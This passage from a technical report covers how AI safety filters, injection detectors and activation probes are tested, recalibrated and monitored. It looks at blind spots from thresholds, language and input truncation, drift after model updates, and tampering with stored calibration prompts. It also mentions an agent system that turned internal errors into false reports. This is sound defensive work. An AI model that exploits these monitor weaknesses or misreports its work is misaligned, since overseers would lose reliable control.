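Recalibrating on real prompts brought false alarms back to about 5%, but it also removed much of the apparent protection, which had come from the excess alarms. On Llama 2, MTK's average coverage of twelve attack families fell from 96.5% to 57.0%.

Xiao found a similar failure with DonkeyRail. He raised its threshold until it flagged none of 192 legitimate replies, then tested it on 192 new ones with different request templates and record formats. The agents ran on the language models GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol.

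| Threshold | Planted instructions caught | False alarms, Luna | False alarms, Sol |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Default | 11 of 19 | 70 of 192 (36.5%) | 98 of 192 (51.0%) |
| Raised | 1 of 19 | 15 of 192 (7.8%) | 69 of 192 (35.9%) |

All 19 planted instructions came through Luna, since Sol never passed one on. In half of the legitimate tasks, the user had asked the agent to quote a record or reuse it as a template, and at the default threshold DonkeyRail flagged every reply that did so correctly. No threshold can fix this, because the score measures resemblance and a good quotation resembles its source. DonkeyRail flagged none of the ordinary acknowledgements at the default threshold, so an office where people rarely quote would see far fewer false alarms.

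Privacy rules sometimes prevent anyone from reading live traffic, which makes a realistic test set hard to build. Faulkner and colleagues designed their error predictors for this situation. The predictors could pick out suspicious verdicts, but their probability estimates for unfamiliar datasets were off by an average of at least 20 percentage points, so an operator can't use them to estimate how often the filter errs. Asking some users for permission to label their requests would give a better estimate, although those who agree may not be typical.

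### Why a high AUROC can hide a missing hazard

A filter can have an AUROC of 0.94 on one kind of attack, which looks excellent, and still catch none of those attacks at a threshold that allows 5% false alarms. This happens if every attack of that kind scores higher than 94% of harmless prompts and lower than the other 6%, because the threshold is then above all of the attacks.

This is close to what happened with one family of attacks on Llama 2. MTK's AUROC for that family was 0.942, but it caught only 11.4% of the attacks at a false-alarm rate of 5.4%. At a false-alarm rate of 7.6%, it caught all of them. The attacks had nearly identical scores, so a small change in the threshold was enough for MTK to catch the ones it had missed.

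Gaps like this were common. Among 16 combinations of detector and language model, 11 had at least one family with an AUROC of 0.85 or more and coverage below 20%. With false alarms limited to 1%, the combination with the highest average AUROC, 0.962, caught 17.4% of attacks on average. A simple linear probe on the same language model had a lower AUROC, 0.938, but caught 41.6%. The probe is the better choice for an operator who can accept only 1% false alarms.

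Repairing one gap can also open another. MTK compares each prompt with a bank of harmless and harmful examples. The researchers replaced a quarter of the harmful examples with ones from a family it had missed. On Llama 3, coverage of that family rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average coverage of the other eleven fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, the same change cut coverage of the other eleven from 47.2% to 9.5%, so the operator has to repeat the whole test after any repair.

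### How many tests a low miss rate needs

If a layer misses a share p of harmful cases, the chance that it catches all of n independent test cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on the miss rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n.

If a layer misses none of 300 harmful test cases, the result supports a claim that its miss rate is at most 1%. Supporting a claim of at most 1 in 10,000 requires about 30,000 harmful cases, and more if the layer misses any.

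| Misses in the test | Upper limit on the miss rate | Cases needed to claim 1 in 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 3.0/n | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 47,000 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 63,000 |
| 5 | 10.5/n | 105,000 |

A good layer can easily fail such a test. If its true miss rate is 1 in 20,000, half the claimed rate, it still has a 78% chance of missing at least one of 30,000 cases. The operator should choose the number of cases in advance, because adding cases until the result looks good will sometimes pass a layer that is too weak. The operator also cannot retrain the layer on the cases it missed and then count those cases as passed.

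These limits assume independent cases, and test sets often contain many versions of the same request. If each original has m versions and ρ is the correlation between results within a group, the number of independent cases that the set is worth is roughly

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

Suppose a test uses 1,000 harmful requests, each reworded 30 ways. If the correlation between results for versions of the same request is ρ = 0.5, the 30,000 prompts provide as much evidence as about 1,900 independent ones, and a test with no failures supports a claim that the failure rate is below about 1 in 650. If the layer always treats all versions of a request alike, the prompts provide only as much evidence as 1,000 independent ones.

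Xiao's 192 legitimate replies came from 24 request templates, eight from each. His 95% interval for Luna's false-alarm rate at the default threshold accounts for this grouping and runs from 21.9% to 51.6%. About 40 independent replies would give an interval that wide, though some of the width comes from letting the mix of tasks vary.

Xiao's raised threshold produced no alarms in 192 replies, so the 3/n formula gives an upper limit of 1.6% on the alarm rate, but the rates on new replies were 7.8% and 35.9%. Xiao had chosen the threshold using those same 192 replies, and the new ones followed different templates. A limit holds only for fresh cases of the kind tested, so it is of little use for predicting how often an attacker who searches for exceptions will succeed.

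### Changing the language

Detecting a sharp drop in coverage takes far fewer cases than proving a very low miss rate. A hundred cases are enough to show a fall from 95% to 60%. The most efficient design tests the same prompts before and after changing one feature, such as the language, and counts the verdicts that change. A language test also needs a control group of prompts reworded in the original language, because rewording alone changes some verdicts.

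*OpenGuardrails* reports F1 scores, multiplied by 100, for several filters that check a model's answers. It lists each filter's score by language and its average across all the languages tested.

| Filter | English | Arabic | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WildGuard | 74.5 | 44.4 | 63.5 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 66.4 | 46.8 | 53.4 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 69.7 | 62.6 | 65.8 |
| Qwen3Guard (8B, strict) | 78.4 | 77.2 | 77.6 |

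*OpenGuardrails* (2025) reports that WildGuard's F1 score is 10 points higher than Llama Guard 4's on average but slightly lower in Arabic. F1 combines misses and false alarms, so an operator would still have to find out which had increased.

Smaller filters can lose more accuracy than larger ones when prompts are not in English. *Unlocking LLM Safeguards for Low-Resource Languages via Reasoning and Alignment* (2025) tested filters on 100 plainly hazardous prompts in six languages. The smallest Llama Guard 3 scored 98.99 in English and 75.78 in Bengali. These appear to be F1 scores, which would mean it caught 98 of the prompts in English and 61 in Bengali, while the larger version caught 98 in English and 91 in Bengali.

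Current filters for agents vary less across languages on average, but individual filters still differ. In *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (2026), five small filters together lost only 0.9 points of coverage in Swahili and Amharic, and their false alarms rose by 0.9 points. One of the five lost 5.5 points of coverage, and the main change in two others was that they blocked more. A filter with 4 billion parameters changed 11.1% of its verdicts in Amharic, while Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen 3.8 27B showed no shift in any group of languages.

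Zhang, Patel and colleagues tested the built-in safeguards of 61 model configurations in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) and found that 22 were easier to get past in English than in languages with little training data. These safeguards come from the models' own training, so the result may not apply to separate filters. It is still a good reason to test every language in use instead of assuming that safeguards are weakest in the rarest one.

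People who speak the language should check the labels. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) reviewed 33 papers that used language models as graders in multilingual work. It found inconsistent results, too much trust in the graders, and heavy reliance on a single grader. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) let human labels overrule the automated grader. It found that safeguards were only slightly weaker outside English, though results varied by type of harm.

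### Changing the length and the format

A test set of short prompts would not have revealed the long-prompt failures that Kramár and colleagues found. An operator should therefore place the same harmful passage at the beginning, middle and end of harmless texts of increasing length. In a similar test by Lek and colleagues, several filters were much less accurate when the decisive words came early in a long prompt.

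Every filter also has a maximum input length, and the software around it may cut off the rest. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) tested detectors of planted instructions on the first 512 tokens of each input, with the instruction placed at the end of a document. If any document was longer than that, the test counted a miss on text the detector never received. In use, the filter returns a normal score for the part it read, so the operator can't tell from the score that text was cut. The operator should find out what happens to the excess text, and either split long inputs into overlapping pieces or give them the "no score" value used for outages.

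A change of format can weaken a filter even more. Filters trained on conversations may be nearly useless on an agent's record of tool calls. *StepGuard* (2026) tested Qwen3Guard and Llama Guard 3 on three sets of such records and found average F1 scores of 19.1 and 15.7, while GPT-5.4, a general model, scored 84.4. The two filters' accuracy, 54.7% and 46.5%, would have made them look only mediocre.

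Each extra language, length or format tested also adds a chance that one result is wrong. If 20 upper limits are each set at 95% confidence, one can be expected to be wrong by chance. For 95% confidence that all 20 hold, the upper limit supported by n cases with no failures rises from about 3/n to about 6/n, so each test needs twice as many cases to support the same limit.

### Harmless requests that look dangerous

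Some test sets measure needless refusals. XSTest, one of the best known, contains 250 safe prompts of ten types and 200 unsafe ones for contrast, according to *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning* (2026). The unsafe prompts matter because a filter that never blocks anything would get every safe prompt right.

A filter that rarely flags anything will do well on harmless prompts, so a useful test also needs harmful ones. Lek and colleagues tested 13 filters on only the harmless prompts from PHTest, a later set, and the largest version of Google's ShieldGemma did best, getting 98% of them right. On the sets that also contained harmful cases, its average F1 was only 35.7, mainly because it seldom flags anything at the standard threshold. The smallest version of IBM's Granite Guardian flagged too much and got only 28% of the harmless prompts right.

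NotInject is a set of harmless prompts containing words that often appear in planted instructions. A larger Granite Guardian flagged 1.8% of the prompts with one such word and 10.6% of those with three, which suggests that the filter reacts to the words themselves. Lek and colleagues' own filter, LLaDA-Guard, flagged none of the 339 prompts, which puts its false-alarm rate on such prompts below about 0.9%. Biswas set three specialised detectors to give 1% false alarms on another harmless collection, and they flagged 13%, 19% and 46% of the NotInject prompts.

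Sets of harmless prompts that look harmful, such as XSTest and OR-Bench, are good for finding words that trigger a filter needlessly, but they can't predict how many users it will refuse. *PGuard* (2026) reports that versions of its own filter blocked between 6.1% and 15.4% of harmless prompts on these two sets, and between 3.7% and 5.1% of real harmless text requests. Even the rates on real requests would be high for a public chatbot. An operator needs ordinary traffic to estimate the false-alarm rate, and the difficult prompts to learn which users the false alarms will affect.

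A filter's false-alarm rate and miss rate belong in the same report. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) reports 9.05% false alarms and 3.30% misses for its filter on one difficult test set. Faulkner and colleagues' three filters had similar false-alarm rates, 6% to 10%, but missed 46% to 59% of harmful cases. Many of those cases were planted instructions, which general content filters often handle badly.

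### When the misses are confident

Expected calibration error summarises how far a filter's probabilities are from the truth. The tester sorts the cases into bins by score, compares the average score in each bin with the share of harmful cases, and averages the gaps:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |average score in bin b − share harmful in bin b|,

where n_b is the number of cases in bin b and N the total. Lek and colleagues instead sorted cases by the filter's confidence in its verdict and compared that with accuracy, but the idea is the same. The table gives some of their results in percentage points, averaged over seven English test sets, along with the log loss.

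| Filter | Calibration error | Range across test sets | Log loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaDA-Guard (8B) | 8.8 | 1.9–16.0 | 0.33 |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 9.5 | 2.5–26.6 | 0.47 |
| WildGuard (7B) | 10.9 | 2.1–23.8 | 0.48 |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 (5B) | 11.8 | 2.5–29.5 | 0.35 |
| Llama Guard 4 (12B) | 12.7 | 3.4–27.1 | 1.69 |
| Qwen3Guard (8B) | 13.8 | 3.2–26.9 | 0.48 |

The ranges are more informative than the averages. Every filter in the table had an error below 4 points on one test set and of 16 points or more on another, so a published average can't replace testing the filter on the operator's own traffic.

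Log loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the filter gave the right label. If the filter gives a harmful request a 10% probability of being harmful, the loss for that request is 2.3. At 0.01%, it is 9.2. Llama Guard 4 has an ordinary calibration error but 3.6 times the log loss of Llama Guard 3, which suggests that it sometimes gives the right label a probability close to zero.

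Confident misses, the harmful requests that score almost zero, matter more than the average error. A lower threshold, a second stage or a human reviewer can catch a harmful request that scored just under the threshold, but these remedies miss one that scored almost zero because it looks like thousands of harmless requests.

Biswas measures this with a severity score, the average of 1 − p over the misses:

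S = (1 / |M|) × Σ (1 − pᵢ),

where M is the set of missed attacks and pᵢ the probability of an attack that the detector gave to case i. He fixed thresholds for three detectors at 1% false alarms on ordinary prompts and kept them for other kinds of input. The miss rate varied from 1% to 97%, but wherever there were enough misses to measure, S was at least 0.99.

The low thresholds help explain why S was so constant. They were between 0.004 and 0.028, and a miss has to score below the threshold, so S could never have been less than 0.972. The result still shows that the scores are bunched near zero, and that an operator can't read a score of 0.01 as a 1% chance of an attack.

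Calibration error on the attacks alone is better evidence, because it doesn't depend on the threshold. On a set of 60 attacks and 778 harmless documents, Meta's Prompt-Guard-2 had an ordinary calibration error of 6.2%, which most audits would accept. On the attacks alone, its error was 90.7%. A detector that gave every case a score of zero would have had an error of 7.2% on the full set and 100% on the attacks, so the ordinary figure is low mainly because most of the documents were harmless. If attacks were rarer, it could be even lower without the detector improving.

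Prompt-Guard-2 still caught 78% of these attacks because its threshold was only 0.004, but it also flagged 14.5% of the harmless documents. A poorly calibrated filter can be useful, but the operator has to set its threshold by counting errors and can't treat its raw scores as probabilities when weighing misses against false alarms. For each hazard, a test report should also include how many of the misses a lower threshold would catch and how many more false alarms it would cause.

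### An acceptance report

In this invented example, a company wants to add a filter to a customer-service chatbot that serves people in English and Bengali. It sets the filter's threshold at 0.7 using data separate from the test data, and it tests the exact version it plans to run. Each harmful test case is based on a different request, and speakers of each language check the labels.

| Test at threshold 0.7 | Cases | Errors | Error rate | 95% upper limit |
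| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful requests, English | 3,000 | 6 misses | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| Harmful requests, Bengali | 300 | 45 misses | 15% | 19% |
| Harmful passages in long English documents | 300 | 0 misses | 0% | 1% |
| Harmless English requests from live traffic | 20,000 | 84 false alarms | 0.42% | 0.5% |
| Harmless English requests with alarming words | 250 | 20 false alarms | 8% | 11% |

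The company can claim that the filter misses at most 0.4% of harmful English requests like those in the test and wrongly blocks at most 0.5% of ordinary English requests. Each claim separately has 95% confidence and applies only to this version of the filter at this threshold. For long documents up to the longest length tested, the company can claim a miss rate of at most 1%.

The test results don't justify combining the three rows of harmful cases into a miss rate of 1.4%, because that number depends on how many Bengali cases the test happened to include. They also don't justify claiming a miss rate of 1 in 10,000 for any row, even the one without misses. Predicting what share of alarms will be correct requires an estimate of how common harmful requests are. The test provides no evidence about false alarms in Bengali, tool calls, or people who deliberately search for gaps.

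On these results, the company could accept the filter for English. In Bengali, it should limit the chatbot to tasks where a miss does little harm, or keep it offline until a better filter passes the same test. The 8% in the last row doesn't have to block the launch, but the company should read the 20 refused requests before launching. If most come from people asking about medicines or self-defence, it will know which customers need another way to get an answer.

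## Keeping a layer working when models and traffic change

An acceptance report covers one version of a filter at one threshold, but the filter and the conditions it works under keep changing. Developers update the guarded model, users send new kinds of requests, and operators replace the filter, as Anthropic did several times in Fable 5's first five months. Probes are especially vulnerable to model updates because they read the guarded model's activations, which change when the model is updated.

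### When the model changes and the probe doesn't

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured how model updates affect guardrail probes. They trained probes on one version of a public language model to recognise harmful prompts, and set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts. Then they swapped in the model's next version, left the probe and threshold unchanged, and ran the same prompts again. They tested 16 updates this way and repeated two of them on a second set of prompts, which gave 18 cases.

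In the first phase, the false-alarm rate at least doubled in eight of nine cases. In the second, it at least doubled in two of nine and fell by more than half in one. The table shows five of these 18 cases.

| Update | False-alarm rate, new ÷ old | Harmful prompts caught | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral 7B, base model to chat model | 17.4 | 40% → 79% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| OLMo 2, base model to first training stage | 5.9 | 71% → 90% | 0.973 → 0.976 |
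| Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, base models | 3.2 | 42% → 57% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| Tulu 3, last training stage | 0.9 | 83% → 81% | 0.987 → 0.987 |
| Mistral 7B chat model, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.055 | 74% → 37% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

The first row shows the largest rise, from 1.01% to 15.12%. The ratio in the table differs slightly from 15.12 divided by 1.01 because it is an average over many random splits of the prompts. AUROC changed by at most 0.0058 in any of the 18 cases.

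Shire and Kim say a probe "fails closed" when its false-alarm rate at least doubles and "fails open" when the rate falls by at least half. This is looser than the usual meaning, since the probe still runs and passes most harmless requests. The last row shows the more worrying kind of failure, because complaints about needless refusals would have fallen just as the probe lost half its coverage.

The researchers warn that the two phases aren't a fair comparison of kinds of update. Most first-phase updates turned a base model into a chat model, and the researchers ran the probe on raw prompts. The second phase mainly covered later updates to chat models, with prompts in each model's own chat format. They chose only the second-phase updates by a rule fixed in advance. Three second-phase cases also changed class when they used activations from a single position instead of averaging over the user's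 message. The counts show that large shifts happen, but they are a poor estimate of how likely the next update is to cause one.

Many of the extra false alarms were on harmless questions that sound dangerous. After the first update in the table, a middle-layer probe flagged 48% of XSTest's safe prompts, up from 5%.

Shire and Kim also trained one model further themselves. Training on one safety dataset shifted the false-alarm rate five to six times as far, on a logarithmic scale, as training on general instructions, so making the guarded model safer may disturb its guard more than an ordinary update does. Small updates weren't safer, since the shortest training run did the most damage. But each result comes from a single run on one model.

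### Why AUROC hides the change

Suppose harmless prompts have scores that follow a bell curve with mean μ and spread (standard deviation) σ. The share at or above a threshold T is

false-alarm rate = 1 − Φ((T − μ) / σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With a mean of 0 and a spread of 1, a threshold of 2.326 flags 1%.

| Harmless scores after the update | False-alarm rate at 2.326 |
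| --- | --- |
| Mean 0, spread 1 (no change) | 1.0% |
| Mean 0.5, spread 1 | 3.4% |
| Mean 0.5, spread 1.2 | 6.4% |
| Mean −0.5, spread 1 | 0.24% |

If harmful prompts have scores with a mean of 3 and a spread of 1, the AUROC is 0.983 and the threshold catches 75% of them. An update that lowers every score by 0.5 doesn't change how the prompts rank, so the AUROC stays at 0.983, but the threshold now catches only 57% of the harmful prompts.

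This simple account fits the real data fairly well. Shire and Kim used only the new mean and spread of the harmless scores, and reproduced the change in the false-alarm rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 90% of 63 second-phase measurements. Many of those rates had barely moved, so they were easy to match. Among the 22 that had moved, the mean and spread together reproduced the change within the same factor for 17, while the shift in the mean alone did so for nine.

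Updating a model can make a probe worse at ranking positive examples above negative ones, which is what AUROC measures. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) tested 2,520 combinations of model, probe and update. AUROC fell by 0.05 or more in 1.9% of combinations when the update only stored the model's weights at lower precision, and in 43–54% when the model was trained further. Probes for personal information lost the most AUROC and probes for refusals the least. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) also found that probes on a small Qwen model lost roughly 0.08–0.10 AUROC after the model was trained on refusals.

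Nobody has explained why these losses are so much larger than the ones Shire and Kim saw. The models, data, tasks, amount of training and probes all differed, with Duan's probes reading only the last token of the prompt. An operator can't assume either result will hold and should check both the ranking and the false-alarm rate.

### Which checks find the damage

After an update, an operator can run several checks that need no new labels. Shire and Kim compared these checks on 156 pairs, each consisting of a first-phase update and a model layer. They counted a pair as damaged if its false-alarm rate had at least doubled or had fallen by at least half.

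| Check | Damaged cases found | Undamaged cases flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ranking: has AUROC dropped by 0.05, or below 0.70? | 1.9% | 0% |
| General shift test: has the distribution of harmless scores changed? | 96.6% | 45.7% |
| Estimated false-alarm rate, from the mean and spread of harmless scores | 91.8% | 10.2% |
| Direct count of stored harmless prompts above the threshold | 93.6% | 11.4% |

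The general shift test (a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test) reacts to any change in the scores, even changes far below the threshold, which affect no decisions. This matters more when damaging updates are rare. About two thirds of these combinations were damaged. If only one update in ten did damage, half the alarms from the estimated-rate check would be correct, but only 19% of those from the shift test.

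A false alarm from any of these checks does little harm, because it only prompts someone to measure more carefully. The direct count is the obvious choice for an operator with a large store of harmless prompts. With 1,000 prompts, only about ten lie above a 1% threshold, so the estimate from the mean and spread is a useful check on the count.

### Resetting the threshold

If the false-alarm rate has changed, the operator can run the stored harmless prompts through the updated model and set the threshold at the score that flags 1% of them. In the bell-curve example with a mean of 0.5 and a spread of 1.2, the threshold moves from 2.326 to 3.29. Resetting the threshold this way brought the average false-alarm rate back to within 2% of its target in all nine first-phase cases.

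Resetting the threshold doesn't restore the old coverage. After the largest rise in false alarms, the Mistral probe was catching 79% of harmful prompts, but only because it flagged so much. With the new threshold it caught 35%, compared with 40% before the update. The operator therefore has to measure coverage again and may decide to accept a higher false-alarm rate to catch more harmful prompts.

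The size of the store limits how precise the new threshold can be. Berlin (2026), in *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production*, gives a planning rule for the number of harmless samples,

n ≈ 4 / (r²p),

where p is the target false-alarm rate and r the relative error the operator will accept. For a 1% target, an error of 25% either way takes 6,400 samples and an error of 10% takes 40,000. With 1,000 samples the error is about 63%, so a threshold meant to flag 1% might flag anything from 0.4% to 1.6%.

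Live traffic is a convenient but unreliable substitute for a store because it contains an unknown share of harmful requests. Shire and Kim tried setting a new threshold at the old one's rank in unlabelled traffic. When the harmful share rose from 1% to 5% between the two samples, the new threshold caught only 21–32% of harmful prompts, because the method counted the extra harmful requests as high-scoring harmless ones.

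The store needs protection for the same reason. A 1% threshold on 1,000 prompts allows ten to score above it, so ten mislabelled harmful prompts can use up the whole allowance. With a store corrupted to that degree, the reset probe caught at most 1.7% of harmful prompts. Operators should restrict who can edit the store, keep a signed copy, and have someone read the highest-scoring prompts before accepting a new threshold.

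They also need a separate, secret set of labelled harmful prompts for each kind of hazard, because someone who controls the model update can weaken detection of one hazard without triggering the ranking check or the estimated-rate check. Testing with 47 to 99 held-out prompts per hazard caught all eight cases where the stronger version of this tampering had clearly worked. The researchers designed this check after seeing those cases, so it may do less well against new ones.

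When the ranking has suffered, a new threshold isn't enough. Duan used unlabelled prompts to fit a map from the new model's activations back to the old ones, and judged by AUROC, this repaired all 111 probes that needed it. But when Shire and Kim tried such maps, the false-alarm rate often stayed more than a factor of 1.5 from its target, so operators who use one still have to reset the threshold. Retraining is simpler for anyone who kept the original labelled prompts, because the labels are still valid and only the activations are new. In Duan's tests, retraining recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC.

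### Failures that stay hidden until the layer is needed

A layer can also stop working altogether between updates without anyone noticing. Engineers at process plants call this a dormant failure. A shutdown valve that has rusted open looks the same as a working one until it has to close. Engineers catch these failures with a proof test, in which someone triggers the safety function on purpose and checks that it works.

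If hidden failures occur at a constant rate λ, the chance that the valve has already failed at time t after a successful test is about λt. Averaged over the interval T between tests, this gives

average probability of failure when needed ≈ λT / 2.

At two failures per million hours, yearly testing (8,760 hours) gives about 0.9%, and quarterly testing gives about 0.2%. The formula assumes that λT is small and that the test finds every fault. If the test finds only a share c, the other faults build up over the equipment's whole life L:

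average ≈ cλT / 2 + (1 − c)λL / 2.

With a test that finds 90% of faults and a ten-year life, quarterly testing gives about 1.1%, which is worse than a perfect test once a year. Testing more often does little about faults the test can't find.

A proof test of a filter sends known harmful and harmless requests through the live service and checks each step of the response. The filter should score each request, the service should block the harmful ones, the fallback should answer where it is meant to, and the alert should reach a person. Scoring the same prompts offline would miss a filter that works but has lost its connection to the service. The test requests need a hidden label so that they don't distort statistics or get an account banned.

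Such tests take seconds, so there is little reason to wait three months between them. Suppose a filter silently stops working once every two years on average. It would be down about 6% of the time with quarterly testing and about 0.07% with daily testing. Twenty harmful prompts that the filter normally catches are enough for a daily test. If its chance of catching each one fell to 50%, independently of the others, it would still catch all 20 in only about one test in a million.

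The analogy is weakest in assuming a constant rate. Metal rusts even if nobody touches it, but software mostly breaks when somebody changes something, so a filter needs a proof test after every change as well as at fixed intervals.

Tests should also be checked to confirm that they fail when a guardrail's rules are switched off. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (Wu, 2026) describes a monitor for an agent system that sometimes turned internal errors into plausible but false reports. Wu disabled the monitor's rules one at a time and confirmed that the past incident behind each rule then slipped through. A rule that makes no difference when switched off provides no protection. The monitor caught all six known failures in the offline test but none of four new kinds, so passing a proof test is evidence only about the kinds of failure it includes.

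### When users change what they send

A detector can miss more attacks as traffic changes, even when the software stays the same. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, trained a detector on one month of attempts to get past models' safety training, then tested it on later attempts from 2023. Its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% in nine months. Attack styles have changed a great deal since then, so detectors may now get worse at a different rate.

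Retraining the detector every week on its own verdicts reduced misses from 4% to 0.3%, with false alarms at 0.1% and no new human labels. Piet and colleagues say this works only while attacks change gradually. Biswas found that detectors of planted instructions often confidently pass new kinds of attack. A detector retrained on its own verdicts would label those attacks harmless and train on the mistake. Retraining also changes the detector's scores, so each weekly version needs a new threshold.

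A filter's false-alarm rate depends on the mix of harmless requests it receives. Sharma and colleagues found that Anthropic's first filter wrongly flagged 1.5% of questions from a general chemistry test and 26% of those from a much harder one. If the harder questions grew from 1% to 5% of chemistry traffic, the false-alarm rate for that traffic would rise from about 1.7% to 2.7% with no change to the filter.

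The stored prompts help separate the two causes. If the rate on stored prompts has shifted, the model or filter has changed. If only the rate on live traffic has shifted, users have probably started sending different prompts, and someone should label a fresh sample to find out what they are.

Tracking overall calibration error can't replace that sample, because a new attack that gets through 100 times in a million requests would raise the error by at most 0.01 percentage points, according to a bound that Biswas proves.

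### Trying a new version in the background

Before letting a new version of a filter block anything, the operator can run it on live traffic beside the old one and only record its verdicts. *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection* (Swanda, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes how Cisco does this for its commercial filters. Cisco never changes finished versions, runs production and trial versions side by side, and moves customers to a new version gradually, with the option of returning to the old one. This is Cisco's own description of its product, but the caution makes sense because a retrained filter may suddenly block something that a customer has been sending for months.

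The most useful results of a trial are the requests that the old and new versions handle differently. Suppose that out of 1,000,000 requests, the new version blocks 600 that the old one passed and passes 500 that the old one blocked. Reading those 1,100 requests shows what the change would do, with far less work than labelling all 1,000,000. It won't reveal requests that both versions get wrong. Live traffic also contains few harmful requests, so the trial should include the stored harmful prompts.

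The people who judge the trial usually built the new version and want it to succeed. Wu therefore wrote down the conditions for switching to the new version before looking at the trial data. The first production run exposed a systematic false alarm, which Wu fixed, and the 26-day trial that followed was clean. The monitor then raised no alarms in 12 days of full operation, so Wu reported its precision (the share of alarms that are correct) as undefined.

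A background trial can't test the switch to live operation. At one point during one system's development, the mode that was supposed to act on the monitor's verdicts silently did nothing. One developer's experience with one system proves little about others, but it is a good reason to repeat the proof test as soon as a new version goes live.

### Who needs to know about a change

Shire and Kim assume that the probe's operator doesn't choose when the model changes, which is realistic when one team trains the model and another maintains its filters. The model team should tell the filter team before every update and keep the old version available until the checks are finished. The notice should cover changes to the chat format and built-in instructions as well as new weights. In three of the second-phase cases, the format or instructions changed along with the model, and the researchers couldn't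 tell which change had moved the false-alarm rate.

The filter team in turn has to tell anyone who uses its scores when it retrains the filter. One customer may block at a score of 0.9 and another may send everything above 0.6 to a reviewer, and retraining can change what both numbers mean. Berlin avoids this by converting each version's raw scores to a fixed scale, on which 0.3 corresponds to a 1% false-alarm rate and 0.5 to 0.1%. On a set of card payments, the actual rates at those two scores were within 2.3% of their targets. Customers can then keep their thresholds, but they still need to hear about changes in coverage, which the scale doesn't hold constant.

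Reviewers need to know when the mix of alarms is about to change, and users need to know when a different model will answer blocked requests. Anyone relying on an old acceptance report should be told that it no longer applies.

Notices get lost, so the software should enforce the rule as well. A filter can store the identifier of the model version the operator last tested it with, and raise an alert when a different version is running. An operator who rents a model may never see this identifier, and would then have to rely on frequent proof tests.

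### A schedule of checks

The intervals below are a starting point for a busy public service. Each check needs a named person who can act on the result.

| When | Check | If it fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Every day and after every restart | Send known harmful and harmless requests through the live service | Switch to the fallback and alert an engineer |
| Before any change to the model, its chat format or its numerical precision | Measure false alarms on stored harmless prompts and coverage on secret harmful ones, by hazard and language | Reset the threshold or retrain, then test again; keep the old model until the new one passes |
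| Before a new filter version goes live | Run it in the background and read the disagreements, with the conditions for switching fixed beforehand | Keep the old version |
| Right after the switch | Repeat the daily test with blocking turned on | Go back to the old version |
| Every week | Compare alarm rates on live traffic and on stored prompts, by subject | Label a fresh sample to find the cause |
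| Every month | Have people label a random sample of passed and blocked requests, and add new harmless ones to the store | Reset the threshold or retrain the filter |
| Every quarter | Repeat the full acceptance test, and switch off each rule in a copy of the system to confirm that the tests detect it | Withdraw the claims that no longer hold, and repair the tests |

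## How other engineering fields design protection

Engineers in power grids, chemical plants, aviation, road vehicles and spaceflight were balancing misses against false alarms long before chatbots had filters. Engineers in different fields rank the criteria differently, mainly because a needless intervention does far more harm in some fields than in others.

### Relays on the power grid

A protective relay measures the current and voltage on a power line and opens a circuit breaker when it detects a fault, such as a short circuit through a fallen tree. Engineers judge relays on dependability (tripping when needed) and security (not tripping otherwise), which correspond to few misses and few false alarms in a filter. The other criteria are selectivity (disconnecting only the faulty part), speed, simplicity and cost.

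Designers have traditionally put dependability first. A fault left on a line can wreck equipment and destabilise generators within a second, while a needless trip usually does little damage because power can take another path. The *Reliability and Security Indicator Dashboard* (2026) from WECC, which oversees grid reliability in western North America, also treats a failure to trip as more severe than a needless trip, because the fault lasts longer and more distant relays have to clear it.

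The industry uses "misoperation" for both kinds of error and for trips that come too late. NERC, which sets reliability standards for North American grids, calculates the misoperation rate by dividing the number of misoperations by the number of times protection systems operated, according to ReliabilityFirst's *2025 RF Misoperation Assessment* (2025). In the last quarter of 2025, the western region had 53 misoperations and 1,223 operations, a rate of 4.3%. Bernhagen's *Addressing Misoperations Risk Through Data Quality, Outreach, and Collaboration* reports that the Midwest's rate for 2024 was nearly 6%, the lowest in six years.

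This rate combines the two errors, but we can roughly separate them using the western figures. Six of the 53 misoperations were slow trips or failures to trip during a fault. If the other 47 were all needless trips, about 96% of the region's trips were correct. When a filter looks for rare harmful requests, the share of flagged requests that are actually harmful can be below 1%. Relays do much better largely because a short circuit usually draws far more current than ordinary use, which makes the two easy to tell apart.

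They are harder to tell apart when the grid is under strain. Many relays estimate the distance to a fault from the ratio of voltage to current,

Z = V / I,

and trip if Z is below a set value. A backup relay uses a higher value than a primary one, so that it can also detect faults on more distant lines whose own relays have failed. Suppose a backup relay trips below 75 ohms. In normal use, the line carries 1,000 amperes at 199,000 volts, so Z is 199 ohms. If other lines fail, the current might rise to 2,500 amperes while the voltage sags by 10%. Z then falls to about 72 ohms, and the relay trips although the line has no fault. (Real relays also consider the timing between voltage and current, which this example leaves out.)

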